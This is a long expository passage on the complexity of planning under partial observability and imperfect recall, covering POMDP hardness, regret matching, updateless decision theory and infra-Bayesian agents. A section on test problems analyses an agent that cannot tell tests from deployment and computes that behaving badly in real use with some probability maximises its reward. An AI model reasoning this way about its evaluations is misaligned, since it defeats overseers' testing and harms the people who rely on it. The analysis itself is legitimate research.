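Most researchers believe that P is smaller than both NP and PSPACE, but nobody has proved either. In the *Computational Complexity* blog post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow listed P versus NP among the problems that AI had not solved. P does differ from NEXP, however, because a theorem from the 1960s shows that exponential-time algorithms can answer some questions that no polynomial-time algorithm can.

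### How much the agent can see

Planning is easiest when the agent always sees the state of its environment, as in a Markov decision process, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent can ignore its history, because the best action depends only on the current state and the number of steps left. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) state in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* that planning takes about K⁴ operations for a problem with at most K states, K actions and K steps. The method is backward induction over states. At each of K steps and in each of K states, the agent compares K actions, averaging over K possible next states for each action. With K = 10, that is about 10,000 operations, although there are 10^100 ways to assign an action to every state and step.

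Planning gets harder when the agent sees only a noisy signal of the state, as in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Dobson and colleagues mention the example of a parent deciding when to feed a baby, who has to guess whether the baby is hungry from its mood and the time since its last meal. Old observations can now matter, so the best action may depend on the whole history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. The agent can replace its history with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, without losing anything it needs. But then it has to plan for every belief it might come to hold, and the number of points in a grid fine enough to cover them all grows exponentially with the number of states.

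*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) surveys the negative results. The central one, proved by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis in 1987, is that planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is no larger than the size of the POMDP's description. Polynomial memory is enough because the agent can explore the tree of histories one path at a time and reuse the memory, but this takes exponential time.

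A construction from 3-SAT shows where some of the difficulty comes from. One clause of a formula is chosen at random and hidden from the agent. The agent then sets all the variables, one after another, and receives a reward of 1 if its settings make the hidden clause true. A deterministic policy is a setting of the variables, and its expected utility is the share of clauses it makes true. The best policy therefore has an expected utility of 1 exactly when the formula has a solution. The agent knows the rules and has no opponent, but it must choose each setting to suit many possible hidden clauses at once. It also observes nothing, a feature that Golowich and colleagues point out in the simpler of the two hardness proofs from 1987.

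According to Golowich and colleagues, even approximating the best expected utility to within a constant error is PSPACE-hard when rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent could instead limit itself to policies that use only its latest observation, but finding the best of these is NP-hard, and that policy may be arbitrarily worse than the best policy overall. If the process never ends and the agent discounts later rewards, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy reaches a given value.

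Even if someone else computed the best policy, an agent might not be able to store it. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that some POMDPs have no optimal policy with a description of polynomial length, unless PSPACE equals a class that most researchers believe is smaller. Golowich and colleagues extended this to approximately optimal policies, under a similar assumption. An agent therefore can't count on finding a short rule that performs well in such a POMDP, however long it thinks beforehand.

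Planning becomes harder again for several agents that share a goal but can't tell each other what they have seen. This is the team from the previous section, in an environment that changes over time. Bernstein and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. A single agent can summarise everything it has seen as one belief about the state. A team member must also consider what the others may have seen and what they will do about it, which depends on their policies in every situation they might be in. A joint policy is an exponentially long table with an entry for each history of each member, so even checking a proposed one can take exponential time. A bounded agent faces the same problem if its later selves act on separate pieces of information that they cannot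 pool.

### Writing out the whole tree

In all these results, the input size is the length of the rules that generate the decision tree. Game theorists usually use the size of the tree instead, which makes the same problems look much easier. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that a single player with perfect recall can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the tree. For the agent with ten steps, backward induction solves 1,023 decision points instead of comparing 9 × 10^307 policies.

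That is an enormous saving, but the tree still grows exponentially with the number of steps. After 100 steps it has about 1.3 × 10^30 decision points, and a computer that handles a billion of them per second would need 40 trillion years. As Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) point out, solving a game from the bottom of its tree upwards is impractical for chess or Go. Solving a POMDP can therefore be easy by one measure and PSPACE-complete by the other.

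Imperfect recall makes the problem hard by both measures, as Koller and Megiddo also showed. We can adapt the 3-SAT construction so that the agent sets only the three variables in the hidden clause. Each time, it knows which variable it is setting but doesn't remember which ones it set before, so it can't work out which clause chance picked. Each clause now adds just seven decision points and eight leaves, so the tree is small, but finding the best policy still solves 3-SAT. Tewolde and colleagues state that the problem is NP-hard even if no path contains more than four moves, each information set has two actions, and the agent is never absentminded.

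Predictors can put an agent with a perfectly good memory in the same position. Suppose the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker makes her prediction by running a simulation of the agent in town. Neither the simulated agent nor the real one can tell which it is, so the two decisions belong to one information set and the agent is in effect absentminded. If it pays with probability p each time, its expected payoff is

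p · (990,000 · p + 1,000,000 · (1 − p)) = 1,000,000p − 10,000p²

which is highest at p = 1. A predictor that runs many simulations in many situations can create much longer expressions, and the agent has to find where they peak.

### Policies as polynomials

Every such expression is a polynomial in the probabilities of the actions, and its highest power is at most the largest number of decisions on any path. Conversely, Tewolde and colleagues show that for any polynomial, one can build a single-player game whose expected utility is that polynomial.

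For example, the absentminded driver's payoff, 4p − 3p², also arises in a different problem that starts with a fair coin toss. On heads, the agent comes to one exit, and continuing gives a utility of 8. On tails, it comes to two exits, and continuing past both gives −6. All other endings give 0, and the agent can't tell the exits apart. If it continues with probability p at each exit, its expected utility is ½ · 8p − ½ · 6p² = 4p − 3p², so the best policy is again to continue with probability 2/3. A longer polynomial requires a chance branch for each term and a decision for each factor in that term.

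Choosing the best policy under imperfect recall is therefore the same problem as maximising a polynomial whose variables are probabilities. Mathematicians already knew that this is hard, even with a single information set. Suppose an agent must twice name a guest at a party and can't remember whether it has already named one. It earns 1 if it names two different people who know each other, and 0 otherwise. Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus proved in 1965 that one optimal policy is to find the largest group in which everybody knows everybody, and name each member with equal probability. If that group has k members, the agent fails only when it names the same person twice, which happens with probability 1/k, so its expected utility is 1 − 1/k. Calculating the best expected utility is therefore at least as hard as finding k, which is NP-hard.

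A close approximation of the expected utility is enough to determine the group's size. Groups of nine and ten people lead to expected utilities of about 0.889 and 0.9, and in general the utilities for groups of k and k + 1 differ by 1/(k(k + 1)). A method whose running time grew only polynomially as the permitted error shrank could therefore find k efficiently. Tewolde and colleagues show that no such method exists for games with imperfect recall, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP without error and in polynomial time on average. This holds even for trees of depth three with a single information set. In later work, Tewolde and colleagues found that removing all chance events doesn't make the problem easier.

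Exact answers raise a further difficulty because the best probability may be irrational. For example, an agent with an expected utility of p − p³ should choose p = 1/√3, or about 0.577. A "yes" answer then may not have the short, checkable proof that NP requires. In 2020 Gimbert and colleagues proved that the exact threshold question is complete for the existential theory of the reals. This class, which lies between NP and PSPACE, contains questions about whether some real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. If the agent accepts a tiny error, the threshold question is in NP.

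### What structure can save

Hardness results concern the worst case. They imply that any algorithm that always finds the best policy will be slow on some large inputs, if the complexity classes differ as expected. They don't imply that most problems are slow to solve, or that the ones a particular agent meets are. Many of the hard cases are logical formulas translated into decision problems, and an agent may meet nothing similar in an ordinary week. The practical task is to find out which features make a problem easy and whether an agent can recognise them.

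One such feature is A-loss recall, which means that the agent may forget its own earlier actions but remembers which decision points it passed through and everything else it observed. The best policy can then be computed in time polynomial in the size of the tree. The agent that had to go right twice without remembering its first choice has A-loss recall, so its best policy was easy to compute, even though making each choice separately could lead to a bad policy.

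Gimbert and colleagues extended the easy class by reordering moves. In their example, someone rolls a die, and then two teammates, Alice and then Bob, each choose a side of a coin. They win if the sides match on an even roll or differ on an odd one. Alice learns only which pair of numbers the roll belongs to (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on), and Bob learns nothing. Treated as a single agent, the team forgets an observation between Alice's move and Bob's, so the game doesn't have A-loss recall. But neither sees the other's choice, so Bob can go first without changing anything. The team then forgets only Bob's choice, which A-loss recall allows. An algorithm can check in polynomial time whether such a reordering exists. Every game without absentmindedness has an equivalent game with A-loss recall, but the equivalent can be exponentially larger, so the general problem stays hard.

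The cost can also depend on how much the agent forgets. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* describes a compact way to represent all of a player's policies when the player always knows how many moves have gone by. Its size is at most of the order of

|H| · (b + 1)^(k + 1)

where |H| is the number of nodes in the tree, b is the largest number of actions at any point, and k measures how much information the player can forget. With two actions, k = 1 multiplies the size of the tree by 9, while k = 10 multiplies it by about 177,000. An agent that seldom loses track of anything important can afford this.

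For POMDPs, the most useful feature is an at least somewhat informative sensor. Golowich and colleagues call a POMDP γ-observable if any two beliefs about the state lead to predictions about the next observation that differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2. Under this condition, an agent that starts with a wrong belief corrects it exponentially fast, whatever the rules for moving between states. Old observations soon stop mattering, so the agent can plan as if it remembered only a short window of recent ones. Planning this way takes quasipolynomial time, meaning the exponent grows like a power of the logarithm of the input's size. For size K = 1,000, the quasipolynomial K^(log₂ K) is about 10^30, while the exponential 2^K is about 10^301.

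Dobson and colleagues get a similar running time from a weaker condition. They require only that some rule for guessing the current state from the latest observation be right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. If ρ is 1/2, at least one of the last ten guesses is right with probability above 0.999. The agent doesn't know which one, so it tracks how likely each is to be the most recent correct guess. Calculating the best γ is NP-hard, but an agent can calculate the best ρ for its sensors in polynomial time, so it can find out in advance whether this method will work.

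Neither theorem provides a practical way for a real agent to plan. In the proof by Golowich and colleagues, each step multiplies the error in the belief by 1 − γ⁴/2^40, so for a sensor with γ = 1/2 the guaranteed window is more than ten trillion observations long. Real beliefs probably converge much faster than the proof guarantees. Both conditions also apply only to environments whose rules don't depend on the agent's policy, which excludes environments with predictors. An agent that can't rely on any of these features can still look for a policy that no single change improves, which is usually easier than finding the best one.

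### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Proving that a problem is NP-hard does not establish how slow the best algorithm must be. For more precise lower bounds, researchers relied for many years on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

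The exponential time hypothesis is false. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes an algorithm, released by OpenAI that October, whose running time has an exponent of order n · log log n / √(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found its central algorithm without human input. Both results have computer-checked proofs.

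No agent will plan faster because of OpenAI's algorithm. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is the same as exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow expects that no version of it will ever beat the solvers people use now. The algorithm also doesn't speed up many other problems in NP, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

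The refutation also doesn't affect the hardness results for NP, PSPACE and NEXP, because none of them assumed the hypothesis. But some of the finer bounds on planning did. Golowich and colleagues used it to show that their algorithm for observable POMDPs was close to the best possible. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm for these problems could have a running time of K raised to a power that grows more slowly than log K, where K is the largest of the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps. Dobson and colleagues extended this bound to their own, larger class of POMDPs under the same assumption. Neither bound now has a proof, but both could still be true, since, as Fortnow notes, the hypothesis's failure doesn't make its consequences false.

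An older assumption probably still gives most of the bound. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It applies to formulas of length L whose clauses can have any number of variables. Under this hypothesis, for every ε > 0, no algorithm can decide in 2^(L^(1 − ε)) steps whether such a formula has a solution. The new algorithms are too slow to violate this. Brunner and colleagues prove that many lower bounds still hold under the older hypothesis with a slightly smaller exponent, even if the translation from 3-SAT is slow, up to a limit.

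The examples involve formulas, graphs and geometry, but the same reasoning seems to apply to planning. To rule out running times below K^(log K) from the old hypothesis, a proof has to translate a formula of size s into a POMDP of size at most about 2^√s. A polynomial-time planner would then solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^(c√s) steps for some constant c, which would contradict the Satisfiability Hypothesis. So it still looks very unlikely that anyone will find a polynomial-time algorithm for observable POMDPs. The bound becomes slightly weaker, with an exponent of (log K)^(1 − ε) in place of log K.

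The compact representation for players who forget has lost a supporting argument too. *Efficient representations* used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that no algorithm can solve these players' single-player games in time f(k) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the tree. That claim now needs a different basis, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis is not an obvious replacement because the claim covers every function f, however fast it grows.

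The main hardness results rest on different foundations, which becomes clear if one asks what would happen to them if someone proved that P equals NP:

| Problem | Input | Complexity | If P = NP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process | Rules | In P | Still easy |
| POMDP with limited steps | Rules | PSPACE-complete | Unknown |
| Several agents that can't communicate | Rules | NEXP-complete | Still hard |
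| One player with perfect recall | Whole tree | In P | Still easy |
| One player who forgets but is never absentminded | Whole tree | NP-complete | Easy |
| One player with any imperfect recall, exact answer | Whole tree | Complete for the existential theory of the reals | Unknown |

*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) concludes from the refutations that lower bounds with no unproven assumptions have become more valuable, though for general computation they are mostly far beyond current techniques. The result for several agents is an exception. P and NEXP are known to differ, so whatever is discovered about 3-SAT, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the best joint policy in every case.

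## Can an agent improve its policy one choice at a time?

An agent that can't find the best policy can start with a rough guess at how it would behave in every situation and improve that guess a little at a time. In each situation, it looks for an action that would raise its expected utility if played slightly more often, and shifts some probability towards it. It repeats this until no such shift helps. This is called gradient ascent because the agent follows the slope of its expected utility uphill.

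If the absentminded driver continues with probability q at each exit, his expected payoff is 4q − 3q², which has a slope of 4 − 6q. Suppose he starts with q = 0.2 and repeatedly adds a tenth of the slope to q. The slope at 0.2 is 2.8, so he moves to 0.48, then to 0.59, 0.64 and 0.65, approaching the best value, 2/3. He only needs the slope at his current policy, so he doesn't have to compare a list of policies.

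The driver can also work out the slope while at an exit. If he expects to continue with probability q at the other exit, continuing at this one instead of leaving gains him (4 − 6q)/(1 + q) on average. He reaches 1 + q exits per trip on average, and multiplying the two gives the slope, 4 − 6q. Tewolde and colleagues prove that this works in every game with imperfect recall. The slope for an action is the expected number of visits to the information set, multiplied by the expected utility of taking that action once and otherwise keeping to the old policy. So an agent can learn which way to change its whole policy by considering only a single departure from it.

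### Where the search stops

The search stops at a policy where no small shift of probability has a positive slope. Mathematicians call this a first-order optimum, or a KKT point after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. Tewolde and colleagues prove that these points are exactly the policies that satisfy the causal version of multiselves equilibrium, also called CDT equilibria after causal decision theory.

An agent that improves its policy one choice at a time can stop at a policy that is not a local maximum. In the game with the payoff 5 · p(L) · p(R) · p(X) + p(R) · p(Y), the first information set also has a third action, C, which earns nothing. An agent that always plays C there, and X at the other set, is at a CDT equilibrium, because a single L or a single R earns nothing either. But if it moves a small probability ε from C to L and R in equal parts, it earns 5 · (ε/2)², which is more than 0. The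 search stops at the original policy because the payoff's slope there is zero, but a small random change to the policy would be enough to restart it.

Tewolde and colleagues describe the difficulty of finding a resting point using the complexity class CLS ("continuous local search"). It contains problems that an algorithm can solve by following a smooth function uphill until it levels off, though this may take very many steps. They show that finding a CDT equilibrium to many digits of precision is CLS-hard, even with a single information set, no chance events and a tree of depth five. It is CLS-complete for games, such as the absentminded driver's, in which one can easily calculate a lower bound on how often the agent visits each information set that it visits at all.

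Finding a CDT equilibrium is probably easier than finding the best policy, which is NP-hard. No problem in CLS can be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, and most researchers think the two differ. The difficulty comes from requiring high precision. If the agent accepts an error of ε, gradient ascent needs a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of 1/ε. But the agent has to accept whichever equilibrium it reaches, because even deciding whether any CDT equilibrium is worth at least a given amount is NP-hard.

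### Sixty-one test problems

Experiments are needed to find out how good these resting points are in practice. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the first set of test problems for this question, with 61 instances of three types, whose trees have between 86 and about 23 million nodes. In simulation problems, an agent can't tell whether it is in a test or in real use, and its operators deploy it only if it behaves well in the tests. In detection problems, the agent searches a network for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and for privacy reasons must forget everyone it found unsuitable. This is like playing Battleship without remembering one's misses. The remaining problems are randomly generated trees with payoffs between 0 and 1.

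The standard method in the comparison was projected gradient descent. It is the search described above, except that whenever a step produces invalid probabilities, it moves to the nearest valid ones. AMSGrad is a variant that adjusts its step size based on the slopes calculated so far.

In regret matching, the agent keeps a running total for each action at each information set, recording how much more that action would have earned than the agent's current mixture. It then plays the actions in proportion to their totals, ignoring any that are negative. A version called RM+ also resets negative totals to zero. Neither version requires the agent to choose a step size. If the absentminded driver uses RM+ and starts at q = 0.2, q jumps to 1, falls to 0.53, and then rises to 0.63 and 0.66.

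The researchers ran each of these methods from 12 random starting points and used the median result. They stopped a run when the remaining first-order gain fell to one millionth, or after 6,000 rounds or four hours (twelve hours for three of the largest problems). They also ran Gurobi, a commercial solver that is guaranteed to find the best policy if it finishes.

| Method | Finished | Matched the best value found | Average rank for convergence among eight methods |
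|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% | 8.00 |
| Projected gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% | 5.08 |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% | 3.35 |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% | 2.80 |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% | 2.70 |

Gurobi finished only on small problems, with up to about 100,000 nodes for simulation problems and 20,000 for the others. On a simulation problem with 34,000 nodes, Gurobi took an hour and 42 minutes to find a policy with a value of 10.44. RM+ found an equally good one in under three seconds.

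Tewolde and colleagues' tables support a smaller speed advantage for regret matching over gradient descent than the "many orders of magnitude" they conclude is typical. Where both methods finished, RM+ was mostly less than twenty times as fast. It took 7 minutes instead of 45 on a simulation problem with 4 million nodes, and 23 minutes instead of 3 hours and 37 minutes on the largest random problem. The differences are bigger where time ran out. On a detection problem with 3.8 million nodes, gradient descent still had a first-order gain of 0.003 left and RM+ only 0.00005. AMSGrad finished most often, but it had the advantage of using the best of 27 settings for each problem, while regret matching has no settings to tune.

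Local search often found an optimal policy. RM+ did so in every simulation and detection problem that Gurobi solved. Local search did worse on random problems, which have little structure, but usually not by much. On one with 7,000 nodes, the best policy was worth 0.53, while RM+ reached 0.50 and gradient descent 0.49. On another with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time but had already found a policy worth 0.69, compared with 0.65 for RM+ and 0.55 for gradient descent.

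### Getting stuck

The policy an agent ends up with can depend on where it starts. In the 10-or-20 case, suppose the agent picks 20 with probability x on heads and y on tails. The slope is 30y − 10 for x and 30x − 10 for y. If the agent takes small steps up these slopes, it ends up always picking 20 when x + y starts above 2/3 and always picking 10 when it starts below. If the starting x and y are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the agent reaches the better policy, always picking 20, with probability 7/9.

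Even a simple simulation problem can have a trap. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent in real use earns 10 for bad behaviour and 1 for good behaviour. Its operators may test it up to twice beforehand, and it earns 0 if it behaves badly in a test. If each test takes place with probability 4/5 and the agent behaves well with probability g, its expected utility is

(10 − 9g) · (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)

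This peaks at about 2.43, when g ≈ 0.55. But at g = 0 its value is 2 and it slopes slightly downwards, so an agent that starts with g below about 0.02 will settle on behaving badly every time.

There is no limit to how bad this can get. Tewolde and colleagues give a family of examples in which every local method they tested can fail. One member has the expected utility

(x¹⁰⁰ − 0.1)² / 0.1

where x is the probability of an action. Always playing this action is worth 8.1 and never playing it is worth 0.1, but the function slopes downwards from 0 until x is almost 0.98. About 98% of random starting points therefore lead to 0.1. The example corresponds to a game in which the agent may have to make 200 indistinguishable decisions in a row, so it is a warning about the worst case more than a picture of ordinary problems.

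Diffractor (2024), a pseudonymous researcher on LessWrong, is more optimistic. *UDT1.01* argues that gradient ascent should work well because a policy has so many separate probabilities. The usual argument is that a point is rarely a peak in thousands of directions, so moving in some direction nearly always improves the policy. That seems right if the choices all interact, but it fails if the problem consists of many separate small ones. An agent that faces 100 independent copies of the 10-or-20 case and starts at random will get stuck in about 22 of them, and its chance of getting stuck in none is about one in 80 billion. It still earns about 89% of the maximum on average, which may be good enough.

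An agent can also escape from a poor policy by making some of its changes at random, as in Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard family of sampling methods. It repeatedly picks a situation at random and redraws its action there, while leaving the rest of its policy fixed. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to

e^(β · EU)

where EU is the expected utility of the resulting policy and β sets how strongly the agent prefers better policies. If it continues for long enough, the share of time it spends at each policy is proportional to the same expression.

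In the 10-or-20 case with β = 0.5, the agent spends 99.3% of its time at the policy of always picking 20. If it starts at the policy of always picking 10, it changes one of the two choices about once in 149 redraws, and about half of those changes lead to the better policy. With β = 1, it spends 99.995% of its time at the best policy, but if it starts at the worse one, it changes a choice only about once in 22,000 redraws. When an improvement requires many choices to change together, the wait can become exponentially long. Copies that can't communicate also have to use the same sequence of random numbers. Otherwise, in Dai's game, one might stop at "A on 1, B on 2" and the other at the reverse.

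### Environments that a bounded agent could describe

All these methods assume that the agent can calculate a policy's expected utility, or the slope of that utility. When the environment contains predictors, this requires knowing how each policy changes what the agent will observe. No bounded agent could store that information for an arbitrary environment, even for ten steps. Diffractor looked for a form of updateless decision theory that a bounded agent could run, and began by restricting the environments.

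In a locally affine environment, the probability of the next observation in any situation is a constant plus a sum of terms, one for each decision point, and each term depends only on what the agent does there. Changing one action therefore changes that probability by the same amount whatever the rest of the policy is. With two actions and two possible observations, describing the environment takes a constant and one number per decision point for each situation. That makes 7 · 8 = 56 numbers for three steps instead of 896, and about a million for ten instead of 9 × 10^310. The length of the description grows exponentially with the number of steps rather than double-exponentially.

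Environments that are not affine have affine approximations near any given policy, just as a curve has a tangent. So an agent with a guess at its own policy can use the shorter description in almost any environment. But if the policy changes a lot, the approximation may be very inaccurate, and can even give "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

The numbers in the shorter description form what Diffractor calls influence measures. The influence of situation h′ on situation h is how much changing the action at h′ changes the probability of what the agent observes next at h. In Counterfactual Mugging, suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability q. Switching from refusing to paying on tails raises the chance of a payout on heads from 1 − q to q, so the influence is 2q − 1. Paying is the better policy when q is above 0.55, or equivalently, when the influence is above 0.1.

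Influence measures also help address the worry that updateless agents might follow a foolish early plan forever. As a rule of thumb, an agent can compare the probability of its present situation with the influence its action there has on how things began. If the probability is much larger, it should mostly try to make the present situation go well, but if the influence is much larger, what matters most is how predictors reacted to its policy at the start. Diffractor suggests requiring that situations where the influence is much larger become increasingly rare over time.

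One version of the affine assumption limits this influence directly by requiring the formula to give a valid probability for every possible policy. With two actions and two observations, the influences on an observation add up to the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy can give it, so their sum is at most 1. At most ten situations can therefore have an influence of 0.1 or more on the same early event. This rules out the environment that rewards only one exact policy, because every choice there would continue to have a large influence forever.

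But it is a strong assumption. The 10-or-20 case already violates it, because the probability of receiving 20 dollars is the product of two choices. A theorem about this class of environments also gives no guarantee for an agent whose prior includes environments outside it.

### The Surprise Game

Even when all the probabilities are affine, the expected utility may not be. In Diffractor's Surprise Game, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It earns 1 if it catches the monster unprepared and 0 otherwise. The monster is prepared with the same probability p with which the agent chooses to fight. The expected utility is

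(1 − p) · 0.5 + p · (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

Its slope is 0.5 − 2p, so the best policy is to fight with probability 1/4, which is worth 9/16. Never fighting is worth 0.5 and always fighting is worth 0.

Instead of adjusting p in small steps, the agent can take whichever action the slope favours. If it believes that its probability of fighting is below 1/4, it fights, and otherwise it takes the safe reward. This simple rule can correct itself. Suppose the agent plays many times and takes p to be the share of past rounds in which it fought. It fights in round 1, which makes its estimate 1, and then plays safe until the share falls below 1/4. It fights again in rounds 6, 10 and 14, and every fourth round after that, so its estimate hovers around the optimum.

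A monster that notices this pattern will be prepared every fourth round, and the agent's average falls to 0.375. Diffractor hopes to avoid such patterns by taking the agent's beliefs about itself from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. If the agent's behaviour followed a simple pattern, a good inductor would learn it and predict the next action with confidence. But the agent plays safe when the inductor is confident it will fight, and fights when the inductor is confident it will play safe. The only stable outcome is for the inductor's probability that the agent will fight to stay near 1/4, without the inductor being able to predict whether it will next be above or below 1/4. The agent then behaves as if at random, without needing a source of random numbers. An opponent with much more computing power could presumably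 still predict it.

### Learning from rewards alone

An agent that doesn't know the rules of its environment may try to learn from experience which actions bring reward. In value-based reinforcement learning, one of the main methods for training artificial agents, the agent estimates the average reward for each action in each state and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies what such agents do when the environment also reacts to their policy.

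They prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and it ends up taking the actions with the highest estimates, any policy it settles on must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses is a best action given that the agent has this policy. In the Surprise Game, an agent that fights with probability p earns 1 − p on average when it fights and 0.5 when it plays safe, so a learner fights more often as long as p is below 1/2. The only ratifiable policy is to fight half the time, which earns 0.5 on average, the same as never fighting. The learner sees what a fight earns at its current p, but not that fighting more often makes the monster better prepared.

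Bell and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem, the two-box puzzle, in which, for any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. An agent that always takes one box earns 10 and an agent that always takes both earns 5, but only the second policy is ratifiable. They also describe a self-driving car that chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers treat it the same way on both kinds of days, and careful driving may do well. Once they know that the car is always careful, they cut in front of it more often.

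Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the agent picks one of two cities, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the agent will be. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes its favourite action except for occasional experiments never mixes evenly, so it can't converge to this policy. Bell and colleagues also built a problem with three actions in which even a learner that mixes its actions smoothly moves away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets close. In other problems, the action frequencies may converge while the policy keeps changing.

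These results are consistent with the finding that a causal agent at an information set gets the slope right, because the two cases differ in what counts as a decision. Suppose the monster prepares by simulating the agent, and the agent treats the simulated decision as another visit to the same information set. A single choice to fight may then be the simulated one, which warns the monster. Adding the effects of a single departure at each decision point gives a slope of 0.5 − 2p, and the search leads to p = 1/4. A learner that counts only the real fights omits the effect of the simulated choice.

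### Keeping account of the other branches

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy introduced in 2020, has an update rule that keeps such effects in view. An ordinary Bayesian agent that sees the coin land tails drops the heads branch from its calculations. An infra-Bayesian agent carries two numbers forward. One, λ, is the probability of reaching its present situation. The other, b, is the contribution to its expected utility from all the cases in which it doesn't reach that situation. It then values a policy at

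λ · (expected utility from here on) + b

Suppose the agent applies this to Counterfactual Mugging with a perfect predictor. On tails, λ is ½. For a policy of paying, b is ½ · 100 = 50, so the policy is worth ½ · (−10) + 50 = 45 dollars. For a policy of refusing, both terms are 0. These are the same values the policies had before the toss, so the later self agrees with the early self and pays.

When the agent has no grounds for assigning probabilities to some hypotheses, it keeps a set of those hypotheses and judges each policy by the one under which that policy does worst. This also allows for predictors indirectly. Within each hypothesis, events may depend only on the agent's actions, but the worst hypothesis can differ between policies, so the events used to judge a policy can depend on the policy itself.

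Diffractor noticed that, under this rule, the agent doesn't have to know how its action affects each of the other situations if it knows the total effect on its expected utility. For example, it might have learned that keeping secrets usually helps without knowing exactly when. With ten steps, this reduces the million numbers to roughly 2,000. The count still grows exponentially, because the agent needs an estimate for every situation it might face. If it could sort similar situations into a limited number of groups, the growth would be polynomial, but Diffractor knew of no principled way to do this.

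Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues implemented the theory in a working program in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). Their agent has a finite list of policies, including randomised ones. At each step it calculates the worst-case expected utility of every policy on the list, draws an action from the best one, and updates λ and b after its observation.

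The agent was tested on a version of Newcomb's problem with 1 dollar in the transparent box and either 10 dollars or nothing in the opaque box. Taking only the opaque box is the better policy if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and the agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. But the programmers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it did not have to learn either.

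The program also avoids searching a large space of policies, because it handles only problems with a single state. If a list allows 11 probabilities for each choice between two actions, it has 11 policies for one choice and about 26 billion for ten. So the experiment shows that the update rule works with a search through all the policies, but not yet that the rule can replace that search.

Judging by the worst case can also increase losses when most worlds are safe, as Aryal and colleagues found in a game with two arms to pull. In risky worlds, the arm that gives rewards more often carries a small chance of losing 1,000. When nearly all worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median loss of 9.6 compared with the best possible play, while a Bayesian agent that wrongly expected safe worlds lost about 610. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent lost 39.6, while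 a Bayesian agent with the correct prior lost only 0.4.

### The missing algorithm

An agent outside such an experiment must form its own beliefs about who is predicting it and how well. This often means guessing the results of computations it can't finish, which is why Diffractor wanted to use a logical inductor. But the agent may need beliefs about exponentially many situations, far more than an inductor can list. Diffractor found a way for an inductor to represent these beliefs implicitly, so that the agent can retrieve the one it needs later. Diffractor considered this a critical step, but not quite enough to complete the design.

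Another difficulty is that an agent keeps learning things it could not have planned for, including the results of its own calculations. Its selves in different situations may then disagree about how their actions affect one another, and each may try to improve the policy by a different estimate of its value. Diffractor announced a series of ten posts, with an algorithm in the eighth, but as of December 2025 the series page listed only the first five.

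## What should be left for the later self to decide?

An agent learns some of what it needs for a good choice only after it has made its plans. If it leaves the choice open until then, its later self can fit the action to what it has learned. Suppose a company has to get a delivery across a mountain range. Snow has closed one of the two roads, and each is equally likely to be the open one. The company can send a truck by either road or send the goods by rail:

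| | North road open | South road open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck by the north road | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Truck by the south road | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Rail | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Best action for each state | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the company has to choose now, it should choose rail, for 5. If it can wait until it knows which road is open, it will earn 8. Writing f(x, a) for the payoff of action a in state x, the general rule is

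max E[f(x, a)] ≤ E[max f(x, a)]

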